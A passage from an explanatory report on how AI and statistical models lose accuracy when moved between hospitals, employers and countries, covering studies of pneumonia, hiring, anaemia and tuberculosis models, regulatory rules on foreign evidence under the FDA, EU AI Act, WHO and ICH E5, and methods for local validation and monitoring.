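The model that tested better at home did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures have margins of error of about 0.09, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The hospitals also used different reference standards. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray could count as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Even moving a model between departments of one hospital could cause problems, since a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

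### Three Mexican employers

A much larger loss occurred between companies in Mexico. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied a hiring platform that sends applicants 42 questions through WhatsApp about traits such as diligence and emotional control. A consumer goods company, a coffee shop chain and a clothing retailer, all large employers, used the same questions. The researchers did not have the platform's own models, so they trained one for each employer to predict which new workers would still be there after 90 days.

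Each model worked well at its own company, with an AUC between 0.855 and 0.914, but was about as good as guessing at the other two, with AUCs between 0.473 and 0.514. Small samples don't explain this. When the researchers split one company's data in half and trained a model on each half, the two models' rankings of applicants had a correlation of about 0.4, while rankings by models from different companies had correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

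The same answers seem to predict different things in different jobs. For applicants with middling scores, more emotional control raised the predicted chance of staying at two companies and lowered it at the third. But the companies also recruited different people at different times. Workers at the consumer goods company averaged 33 years old and were mostly men, while those at the other two were about 25 and slightly more often women.

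The high scores at home are also somewhat suspect. A simple model that added up the effects of the answers had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.58, so most of the accuracy came from complicated combinations of answers. Some of those combinations could reflect how each company collected its data, and these would also be useless elsewhere. Either way, an employer would have gained nothing by buying another company's model, even one from the same country.

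### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

To measure the effect of a country, researchers need to hold the questions and the reference standard constant. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) came close. It used standardised household surveys of 68,856 children under five in 16 countries and counted a child as anaemic below the same haemoglobin level everywhere, after adjusting for age and altitude. Four types of model predicted anaemia from facts such as the child's age and height, the mother's education and the family's wealth.

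In a leave-one-country-out test, the researchers trained models on 15 countries and tested them on the remaining one. They summarise the results as an AUC of 0.58 to 0.69, but their full table ranges from 0.495 to 0.701. The most accurate model within countries was TabPFN, which was pretrained on many artificial tables. Its average AUC was 0.685 when it was trained and tested in the same country and 0.630 when it was tested in an unseen one, so it lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing.

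Logistic regression, a much simpler method, averaged an AUC of 0.664 at home and 0.633 abroad, so the more sophisticated model's advantage disappeared in a new country. But logistic regression also produced the worst single result, an AUC of 0.495 in Bolivia, where the other three models scored 0.64 to 0.66.

Brima and colleagues also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of the others, which gave 240 pairs. Most AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.72, and a few were as low as 0.40. An AUC of 0.40 is below 0.5, which means the model tended to rank healthy children above anaemic ones. Models from Ghana, Guatemala and Haiti transferred relatively well, and those from Armenia and Jordan transferred poorly. Good transfer from one country to another did not guarantee good transfer in the opposite direction.

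Incomplete data may explain some of this. Every child's record in Armenia, Bolivia and Jordan lacked at least one of the facts the models used, and the researchers filled the gaps with typical values. The surveys also took place between 2008 and 2024, so those for some pairs of countries were more than a decade apart.

A few local examples can be enough to train a usable model. With data from fewer than about 200 local children, TabPFN did better than the other methods, and in countries such as Guatemala and Haiti its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression at the smallest sample sizes. But the researchers trained these models only on local data and did not try adding local examples to a model from abroad, so the study can't show whether a ministry would do better to adapt a foreign model or train a new one.

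### British models in Vietnam and a survey rule in South Asia

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) took models developed in British hospitals and tested them in Vietnamese ones. They stress the need to adapt models to each health system, and name funding, old infrastructure and scarce digital records as obstacles in poorer countries. Such a comparison can help a Vietnamese hospital decide whether to use a British model, but it cannot isolate the effect of the border, because wealth, equipment and record-keeping also differ between the two countries.

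A study of five South Asian countries found almost no loss in model performance across borders. In *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia*, Mullick, Nourin and colleagues (2026) used survey data on 796,374 women in Afghanistan, India, Myanmar, Nepal and Pakistan. Models trained on four countries and tested on the fifth lost an average of 0.006 in AUC.

That result is weak evidence about human behaviour, because the models predicted which women the survey would select for questions about domestic violence, and a rule largely decides this. Interviewers generally choose one eligible woman per household, so a woman who lives with two other eligible women has a one-in-three chance once her household is in the sample. The same survey programme applies this rule in all five countries, so the rule transferred between them. When the researchers added details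 such as education and marital status, the models did slightly worse in an unseen country than a local model that used only the household information.

### What the border adds

The next table compares imported and local models on the same people, so an easy or difficult test group doesn't distort the result. The figures for the 16 countries are averages for TabPFN.

| Where the models were tested | AUC of local model | AUC of imported model | Loss |
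|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, with a model from Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.03 |
| Mount Sinai, with a model from the NIH | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.11 |
| Three Mexican employers | 0.855–0.914 | 0.473–0.514 | 0.36–0.44 |
| 16 countries, childhood anaemia | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.06 |
| Five South Asian countries, survey selection | – | – | 0.01 |

The two largest losses each occurred within a single country. Moving a system within a country can therefore hurt its performance more than moving it abroad, although the tasks in the table differ too much to show that borders are harmless. In the tuberculosis studies, CAD4TB's sensitivity likewise differed more between two groups of South Africans than across seven countries.

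A border is still a sensible warning sign, because many things change there at once, including treatment guidelines, pesticide bans, phone tariffs and sometimes the language. The country itself causes the error when a chatbot recommends a pesticide banned there, but it is only a rough guide to how many patients have the old scars that X-ray software handles poorly.

None of these studies fully separates the effect of changing countries from the effect of changing locations within one country. Brima and colleagues' local tests used children from the same national survey as the training data, so some of the loss of 0.06 might also appear between two provinces of one country. Researchers could better separate the effects by training a model in one province, then testing it in another province and in a foreign one with similar patients and equipment. Any extra loss abroad would be better evidence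 that the country itself has an effect.

### When reweighting repairs a model

If a model does worse because the new country has a different mix of people, a calculation can sometimes correct it without new outcome data. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population can be carried over to another. In its simplest form, their result is:

P\*(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) × P\*(z | x)

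P is a probability in the old country, and P\* is a probability in the new one. The vertical bar means "given". The outcome is y, the model's output is x, and the group a person belongs to is z. Σ<sub>z</sub> means the sum over all groups.

Suppose y is whether a person has tuberculosis, x is whether X-ray software gives a positive result, and z is whether the person has had tuberculosis before. Past tuberculosis makes a false alarm more likely.

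| People with a positive X-ray result | Share in old country | Share in new country | Share who have TB now (old country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had TB before | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Had TB before | 20% | 60% | 10% |

In the old country, 42% of people with a positive result have tuberculosis (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). For the new country, the formula gives 26% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). A programme there should expect to need almost four sputum tests to find one case, instead of between two and three. It can estimate this just by running the software and asking people with a positive result whether they have had tuberculosis before.

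The calculation requires enough people from each group in the old data. If only 20 people there had a positive result and earlier tuberculosis, the 10% in the table would come from two cases. One more case would raise it to 15% and raise the estimate for the new country from 26% to 29%. If the old data contained nobody from a group, such as miners, the formula could not produce an estimate for them.

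### When the relation itself has changed

Reweighting also assumes that a positive result means the same thing within each group in both countries. Suppose a fungal infection common in the new country causes shadows on X-rays similar to those of tuberculosis. Among people with no history of tuberculosis, only 30% of those with a positive result have the disease, instead of 50%. The true share across both groups is 18% (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1), but the formula still gives 26% because it uses the 50% from the old country.

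As with the anaemia app, only new laboratory tests would reveal the mistake. Sputum tests on 100 people with a positive result and no earlier tuberculosis would probably be enough, since about 30 would have the disease instead of the expected 50. If both countries had people with the fungal infection and recorded who they were, the programme could treat them as a separate group and use the formula again.

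The assumption also fails if prevalence changes within the groups. The programme can fix this by correcting the odds in the same way as for the anaemia app, but it needs an estimate of local prevalence in each group.

If the same answers predicted staying at one company and leaving at another, reweighting could not have fixed the hiring models. It can make one company's applicants resemble another's in age or sex, but it doesn't change what their answers predict. The method for launching a phone-based credit score in a new country has the same weakness, and a lender can find out whether it matters only by making some loans and seeing who repays.

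## What regulators accept as evidence from another country

Some faults in an imported AI system show up only in local outcomes, but few regulators require developers to collect data on those outcomes before selling in a new country. Medical regulators have the most detailed rules on evidence from abroad. The table compares the main medical rules and the European Union's AI Act, which also covers uses outside medicine.

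| Rule | Who has to act | Evidence about the place of use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a foreign approval | Importing country's regulator | Often none | In use |
| US rules on foreign data | Device makers | Reasons why the results apply to American patients and practice | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10(4) | Developers of high-risk systems | Data suited to the setting of use | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
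| WHO recommendation on tuberculosis software | Health ministries and programmes | A locally chosen threshold | Current, not binding |
| WHO prequalification of tuberculosis software | Manufacturers who apply | Data from at least two world regions, in a 2024 draft | Pilot |
| ICH E5 guideline | Drug companies | Sometimes a small local study | In use for medicines only |

### Relying on another country's approval

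Reliance means that a regulator bases its decision partly or wholly on another regulator's review. Checking medical software takes engineers, statisticians and doctors, and a country with a handful of device reviewers can't repeat that work for every product. MLO's *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test* (2024) reports that even WHO used a review by Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority, when it approved an Xpert test for tuberculosis.

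A regulator that relies on another country's approval may be relying on documents that contain nothing about its own country. Reviewing the same documents again might add little. Google's European CE mark covered the use of its eye-disease software in Thailand, while the company was still awaiting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* notes that both the European and American standards focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. A reviewer in Bangkok could have read the whole European file without learning that Thai nurses took photographs with the ceiling lights on.

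Under India's Medical Devices Rules, which took effect in 2018, an importer can generally get a licence without a clinical study in India if the device is already on free sale in the EU, Japan, the United States or a few other places. To avoid a local study, a device with no equivalent on the Indian market must also have been sold for two years in one of a short list of countries. There must be no reason to expect it to work differently in Indian patients, and the importer must promise to study it after launch.

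For software, "no reason to expect a difference" may only mean that nobody has checked. One eye-screening product with US approval performed too poorly to stay in Duggal and colleagues' study in northern India.

### American rules on foreign data

The FDA does its own reviews but accepts studies from abroad. For the riskiest devices, its regulations allow approval on foreign data alone if the data apply to the American population and American medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the FDA can check the data, by inspection if necessary. Since 2019, foreign device trials have also had to follow good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials ethically and keeping reliable records.

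Differences in medical practice matter as much as differences in population. The eye-screening device IDx-DR did well or badly in the same Dutch patients, depending on which grading criteria the specialists used. Regulators who accept the better result need to know whether doctors in their own country use the same criteria.

Software that reads medical images usually has an easier route to the American market than the riskiest devices. Under one US rule for such software, included in a draft specification by WHO (2024), developers must test enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate accuracy in the intended patients and on the intended equipment. This is more specific than a rule that requires only a general judgement that foreign data apply. But neither rule sets a minimum number of American patients, so a developer can argue that a foreign sample is similar enough, and the FDA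 has to decide case by case.

### The EU's duty to use suitable data

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and stand-alone uses such as credit assessment. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires a developer's training and testing data to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used. This requirement applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose".

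A credit model for Finland would therefore need data that take account of how Finns borrow and repay. The article doesn't specify how many Finnish borrowers the data should include or how accurate the model must be among them. (Another article deals with accuracy.)

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, regulators must presume that a system complies with the data requirement in Article 10(4) if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a law firm's copy of the act's explanatory text, shows that lawmakers meant this to cover only that requirement. The presumption adds little, because Article 10(4) already requires more or less that kind of data, and neither article explains how closely the data must match the setting.

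A developer could satisfy the wording and still publish a misleading result. Zech and colleagues trained and tested a pneumonia model on X-rays from the same two hospitals, and its AUC was much higher on the combined test set than on either hospital's X-rays alone.

Article 10(4) is not yet in force. Lawmakers had planned to start the high-risk duties in August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The delay did not cover the part of the act that contains Article 42, so the presumption of compliance took effect more than a year before the duty itself.

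### Systems already on the European market

The new regulation also lets a company keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit of that system before the start date and doesn't significantly change the design.

If a company launched a credit score in Portugal in 2027 and sold it unchanged to a Finnish bank in 2029, Article 10(4) would not apply, even though the borrowers would be new to the model. Retraining the model on Finnish borrowers first might count as a significant change and make the article apply. The grace period could therefore give companies a reason to leave a model as it is, when most of the transfer studies would support changing it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

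In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The EU's lawmakers rejected the proposal in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Commission can still limit particular duties, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where it will do so.

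Once the duty applies, it may do little to help countries that rely on European approvals. The developer specifies the setting where the system is meant to be used. If it names only European clinics, a certificate from 2029 will show that the data suited those clinics, but a Thai regulator will learn nothing from it about Thai clinics.

### WHO's approval without a threshold

Unlike the EU, WHO expects health programmes to measure something locally. WHO (2021) conditionally recommended tuberculosis software, rating the certainty of the evidence as low, and WHO (2025) kept the recommendation conditional.

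The evidence came from three evaluations in different populations. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the results could not be combined into one estimate for each product, so the experts saw ranges. They found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold. WHO therefore calls it "essential" to choose the threshold separately for each setting and population, and provides the toolkit described earlier for doing so. WHO cannot enforce this advice, so a programme can still use the manufacturer's default threshold.

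By 2024 all three products behind the recommendation had new versions, and many competitors had appeared. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reproduces WHO's account of its response. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva organisation that evaluates medical tests, assessed it on an independent platform. Six products met WHO's standards.

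As Chen and colleagues point out, neither the recommendation nor the 2025 statement sets a universal threshold. Part of the reason is that the right threshold depends on what a programme can afford, so an expert committee in Geneva can't choose one for every country. In a large screening project in the Philippines, raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests saved from about 25% to 42%, but also the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. The true share missed could be higher, since the project rarely tested people with low scores.

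The six approvals therefore help a ministry choose a product, but they do not help it choose the score at which to order a sputum test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a WHO official among its authors, concludes that independent comparisons do not replace a local check.

### Evidence from two regions

WHO has since begun to treat the software more like other medical products. Its prequalification scheme vets products that countries with few resources need. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 WHO extended the scheme to a pilot assessment of tuberculosis software.

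The 2024 draft combines several of the approaches above. A manufacturer can submit European, American, Japanese or other certificates as proof that a regulator has authorised its product, but it also needs external validation for each use, a comparison with at least three radiologists and test data from at least two of WHO's six world regions. The draft recommends more than 15,350 participants for a screening study in which 2% of people have tuberculosis, and more than 3,100 for a study of patients with symptoms in which 10% have it. Either study would include about 310 cases, nearly nine times the 35 from Tanzania in the seven-country study.

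Testing in two regions, the draft's minimum, may not reveal poor performance elsewhere. CAD4TB caught enough cases at the common threshold in South Africa and Vietnam, which belong to different regions. A manufacturer with data from those two countries would have met the minimum without discovering how many cases the software missed in Tanzania. The draft also excludes scanned film from the accuracy tests, so the results would not apply to a clinic like the Ugandan one that used film until 2022.

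The draft leaves health ministries to assess clinical utility. Prequalification can show that a product detects tuberculosis, but a ministry has to find out whether using it gets more people treated.

### Small local studies for medicines

A product that WHO has approved without a threshold is a little like a medicine with no stated dose. Drug regulators have had an agreed way to handle doses in new countries since 1998, when what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) issued its E5 guideline, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*. The guideline is meant to spare companies from repeating every trial in every region. "Ethnic factors" include genes and body weight, but also diet, climate and medical practice.

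Suppose a company has shown in 5,000 Europeans that a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes, and now wants to sell it in Japan. E5 allows three main answers:

- The company needs no new trial if the drug is unlikely to be sensitive to ethnic factors and doctors in the two regions practise in similar ways.
- If Japanese patients may respond differently, but medical practice is similar and doctors know this type of drug well, a short study of its effect on blood pressure may be enough.
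- If the right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the type of drug is unfamiliar, the company may need a controlled trial in Japan.

Regulators call the local study a bridging study because it lets them extend the foreign results to the new region. If the same dose lowers blood pressure by the same amount in Japan, they can accept the European evidence on strokes. If half the dose has the same effect, they can accept that evidence for the lower dose. If no dose works as expected, the company needs more trials.

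Assessing safety may require a larger sample. Under the guideline, about 300 patients are generally enough to assess side effects that occur in 1% of people. With that many patients, the chance of seeing no case of such a side effect is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

### How far the model fits software

Choosing a local threshold for tuberculosis software is much like adjusting a drug dose. In Vietnam, a local study could have corrected CAD4TB's threshold, and the rest of the foreign evidence would still have been usable. In Tanzania, no threshold met WHO's target, so a local study would have shown that the foreign evidence did not apply there.

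The first step of E5 is harder to copy for AI. Chemists can often predict from how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug whether it will act differently in another population. Nobody can yet inspect a neural network and rule out that it relies on, say, the metal markers of one hospital. A software developer would therefore have a weaker case for skipping the local study altogether.

The local study may also need many participants, because only people with tuberculosis provide evidence of a test's sensitivity, whereas most people who take a blood-pressure drug provide some evidence of its effect. Finding 100 tuberculosis cases requires testing about 5,000 people where 2% have the disease, or about 640 in a clinic like the Tanzanian one, where 15.6% did. Even with 100 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

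Software, unlike a medicine, also changes after approval. A bridging study of CAD4TB version 6 would have given false reassurance about version 7, which missed far more cases at the same threshold.

### Credit, farming and speech

Credit scores, farm apps and speech recognisers rarely go through product reviews like those for medical devices. The EU will be a partial exception for credit. According to the National Law Review, the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit assessment begin in December 2027. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act, adds that anyone using a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness must first assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. That assessment could identify who might lose from a wrong refusal, but it doesn't test whether the score predicts repayment. The act also doesn't protect a borrower in Kenya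 or Peru whose local lender buys a score built elsewhere.

The EU AI Act does not list farm advice or ordinary speech recognition as high-risk uses. A company can sell a leaf-diagnosis app in a new country without showing any regulator how it performs on local crops. Separate EU rules have applied to general language models since August 2025.

Germany's dialect software is more likely to count as high-risk because the list includes systems that help officials examine asylum applications. As an existing system used by a public authority, it would have to comply by August 2030, 13 years after the migration office began using it.

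## What evidence a decision to deploy should rest on

A hospital or ministry usually has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and medical researchers disagree about where that evidence should come from.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model for predicting which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The AUC was 0.77 overall, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The predicted probabilities were even less dependable, since deaths in a new group could range from about a quarter to almost twice the predicted number. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a local study before each use, even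 for a model that has done well in dozens of places.

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) suggest that external validation may not be necessary. They would replace it with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model before using it and again at intervals. Their main example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the American records company Epic. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. The company has since said it will adjust the model to each hospital's patients.

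### Why external tests are still useful

The sepsis model is also a good argument for external validation, which is how researchers exposed its weakness (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). Every hospital could then read the result, whereas with local tests alone each would have had to discover the problem for itself. If 50 hospitals each needed 139 cases for a reasonably precise test, together they would need almost 7,000 cases to learn what a single study might have shown.

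External tests on stored data are fairly cheap and put no patient at risk. For that reason, *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, which draws on British breast screening, recommends them as the first stage of independent testing, to measure technical performance before anyone tries the tool in a clinic.

Many clinics can't run their own studies. Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, found 475 studies, of which 144 had reached external validation. Only four of the 144 came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. These figures count publications rather than capacity to run studies, but they suggest that a district hospital in such a country is unlikely to be able to retest every product each year.

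An external test can rule out bad models for everybody. If a model looks promising, a local test can show whether it works in a particular clinic.

### A sequence of tests

The following steps run from cheapest to most expensive, and a buyer can stop as soon as one reveals a problem that nobody can fix.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the settings on paper | Differences in equipment, patients, definitions and follow-up care | Whether those differences affect the output |
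| Test on stored local data | Accuracy among past patients, and a starting threshold | Recent changes, and people missing from the records |
| Run a silent trial | Faults in the live data, and current accuracy | How staff and patients respond to the output |
| Run a supervised pilot | Rejected inputs, delays and completed referrals | Rare harms, and how the service runs without extra help |
| Monitor routine use | Gradual changes and the effects of updates | Missed cases, unless someone checks people the system cleared |

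For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues asked British hospital physicists for the settings of their breast X-ray machines. The information came from routine test images, so the audit needed no patient data. The replies covered 498 machines of seven models. Each model had between two and seven versions of the control software in use across its machines, and radiation doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard dose.

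The audit didn't test any AI, so it can't show which of these differences matter. But Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many women for further tests after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines. People could hardly see the change in the images. A screening programme could use a list of its machines and their software to decide where to test first.

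In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored X-rays, mostly from 2016, of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months to find cancers the human readers had missed. The software caught 54.1% of all the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was about one percentage point lower than the reader's.

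The researchers then ran the software silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on the old data. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new X-rays, so the main problem was the threshold. In the old data, the software had already recalled 10.9% of women on a newer model of X-ray machine, which had taken only 4,692 of the X-rays, compared with 6.3% on the older model from the same manufacturer. A buyer should therefore use the most recent records available and check the results for each machine.

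In a silent trial, the system runs on live local cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. Kwong and colleagues ran one at a children's hospital in Toronto for a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on held-out images from the original data to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

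The researchers first suspected that the new patients' ages, or the side of the swollen kidney, were causing the model's errors, but adjusting for these barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Processing the new images and saving them as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on new patients. A team that repairs a model using one set of patients needs to test the repair on another set.

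According to *STEP* (2026), a review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI, of varying quality, in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that such trials have no formal guidelines and that some measured things of no clinical use.

A decision to deploy should rest partly on a supervised pilot. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial designed to compare two ways of screening 2,364 people for diabetic eye disease. One group gets a result from software and counselling immediately, while the other waits for a human grader's result, which typically takes two to four weeks. The main measure is the share of people with referable disease who then attend the eye clinic, so a correct result counts only if the person attends.

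Pilots of this kind test a whole service, so the software may account for only part of any benefit. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening (uncertainty range 1.18 to 3.03). The gain was largest where clinics had also switched from routinely referring everybody to referring only people with signs of disease.

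A pilot also has to include a count of rejected photographs. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, could not calculate how many people had dropped out of the screening programmes it covered, because the studies lacked data on unreadable photographs.

### Rules for adjusting and stopping

Monitoring has to cover more than the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUC did not steadily decline.

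A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the model is helping patients. If it correctly identifies patients at high risk of dying and doctors then save them, fewer patients will die than it predicted.

A rule needs a limit and an action to take when the limit is exceeded. Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the software's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After two weeks they raised the thresholds. The software then met the limit at one service, where it recalled 6.7% of women and the first reader recalled 4.7%, but at the other it still recalled 10%, compared with the reader's 4.7%. The trial was silent, so no woman was affected. In routine use, the programme would have needed to decide beforehand whether to adjust the thresholds again or switch the software off.

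The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a clinic photographs 50 people a week, the software normally rejects 10% of the photographs, and the clinic stops using it whenever the rate reaches 16%. Chance alone would trigger the rule about one week in eight. If the clinic applied the same limit to 200 people a month, it would have a false alarm in fewer than one month in 100, but might take longer to notice a broken camera. It could check the equipment when the weekly rate reaches the limit and stop using the software only when the monthly rate does.

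None of this detects missed cases, so a specialist also has to examine a random sample of the people the system cleared, much as doctors checked a sample of photographs from the Indian eye-screening programme.

### How many people a local test needs

The main obstacle to measuring sensitivity is finding enough people who have the condition. The usual formula is:

number of cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

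In this formula, s is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the result is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 139 cases after rounding up. Dividing the number of cases by the prevalence gives the number of people to test.

| Margin of error | Confirmed cases | People tested at 10% prevalence | People tested at 1% prevalence |
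|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 13,900 |
| 3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |

The first row matches the Tanzanian part of the seven-country tuberculosis study. The second row is within the rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues cite. A clinic that tests 50 people a day would need 28 working days to reach 1,390 people and 278 to reach 13,900.

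These are minimum figures. If the software rejects 20% of the photographs, the study needs about 1,740 people instead of 1,390. A programme that wants separate estimates for two kinds of camera needs 139 cases for each. Kelly and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin within five points would take 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women. That number of examinations may be too low, because screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women in their data. At that rate, finding 150 cancers would take nearly 19,000 examinations.

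### Pooled studies and enriched samples

A small country needs as many cases as a large one, so neighbouring countries have good reason to pool theirs. Five countries that each find 28 cases would have 140 together, enough for an overall margin of error of five points. But the margin for each country would be about 11 points, and the average could hide poor results in some of them, as it did in the seven-country tuberculosis study. A regional study should therefore publish each country's results, however rough. It will also be more useful if its clinics use the same cameras and case definitions.

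A team can also save money by enriching the sample with known cases, for example by using 139 stored photographs of people with the disease and 139 of people without it instead of testing 13,900 people. If the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 90% of its positive results in this sample would be correct, but only 8% would be correct in a population where 1% of people have the disease.

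The team can correct that figure with arithmetic, but correcting for who is in the sample is harder. Stored cases include only people whose disease was found, so the hardest cases may be missing. The healthy group may be unusually healthy. Researchers may also have left out people whose diagnosis stayed unclear, a fact that would not have been available to the software on the day of the test. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models in hospital records, points out that a silent trial can expose this kind of faulty selection.

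Enrichment can also correct a sample that is missing cases. Local records sometimes lacked cancers diagnosed between screening visits, so Kelly and colleagues added known cases at random until each service's sample matched its reported rate. They also excluded women who had no later screening and no recorded cancer, which may have removed some women who struggled to attend.

A compromise is to give the reference test to everyone the software flags and to a random tenth of the rest. Suppose the software flags 900 of 10,000 people, and 90 of them have the disease. The test then finds one more case among 910 of the 9,100 people the software cleared. Because only a tenth of that group was tested, the case counts as ten, and the estimated sensitivity is 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90%. This takes 1,810 tests instead of 10,000, but the estimate is much less precise. If the 910 had happened to include two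 cases, it would have been 82%, and with none it would have been 100%.

### Where to test

Few programmes can test everywhere, and the easiest place to test is often a well-equipped teaching hospital. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar choice of test sites for a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. Researchers could run experiments on only a few of the hundreds of routes between migrants' home districts and the places where they work.

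The method uses an earlier experiment in Bangladesh and facts about each route, such as distance and household income, to estimate how much a result on one route would reveal about the others. It then picks the routes where experiments would most improve decisions about all of them. The best choices were fairly typical routes where the benefit was uncertain. The researchers calculated that an experiment on one randomly chosen route could be worth almost nothing. Testing where the programme looked most promising, and assuming the same result elsewhere, could do more harm than running no new experiment.

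Suppose a country is deciding whether to deploy an AI system in 60 rural clinics with old cameras, 35 town clinics with newer ones and five teaching hospitals. Testing it in one rural clinic and one town clinic would give a better picture of how it would perform across the country than testing it in two teaching hospitals. Typical sites are best for decisions about the average clinic, but testing only there could miss a fault that affects just a few clinics. Evaluators concerned about safety should add at least one site where they expect problems, such as a clinic with frequent power cuts.

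### How much evidence is enough

Not every system needs all five steps. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the requirements should depend on how widely a hospital will use a model and on the consequences of its errors, with no universal minimum. A dictation tool whose text a doctor reads before signing could go into use after a short local test. Software that decides on its own which women need no further cancer tests should go through all five steps.

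It also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. A lender can reconsider a rejected applicant next month, but a farmer can't restore a cassava plant uprooted because an app wrongly labeled it diseased. A person with undetected tuberculosis may infect others before the next screening.

The last consideration is the care people get now. In British breast screening, two people already read each mammogram, so women lose relatively little if researchers spend another year testing software. Where there is no screening, women can lose much more from a year's delay.

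### The cost of delay

Suppose a district has 10,000 people with diabetes and no eye screening, and 400 of them have disease that threatens their sight. If software catches 90% of these cases and half the people flagged attend a clinic, 180 of the 400 reach a specialist in the first year. Even with a sensitivity of 60%, 120 would. Waiting a year for a precise estimate of sensitivity would delay treatment for all of them, and some would lose sight they could have kept.

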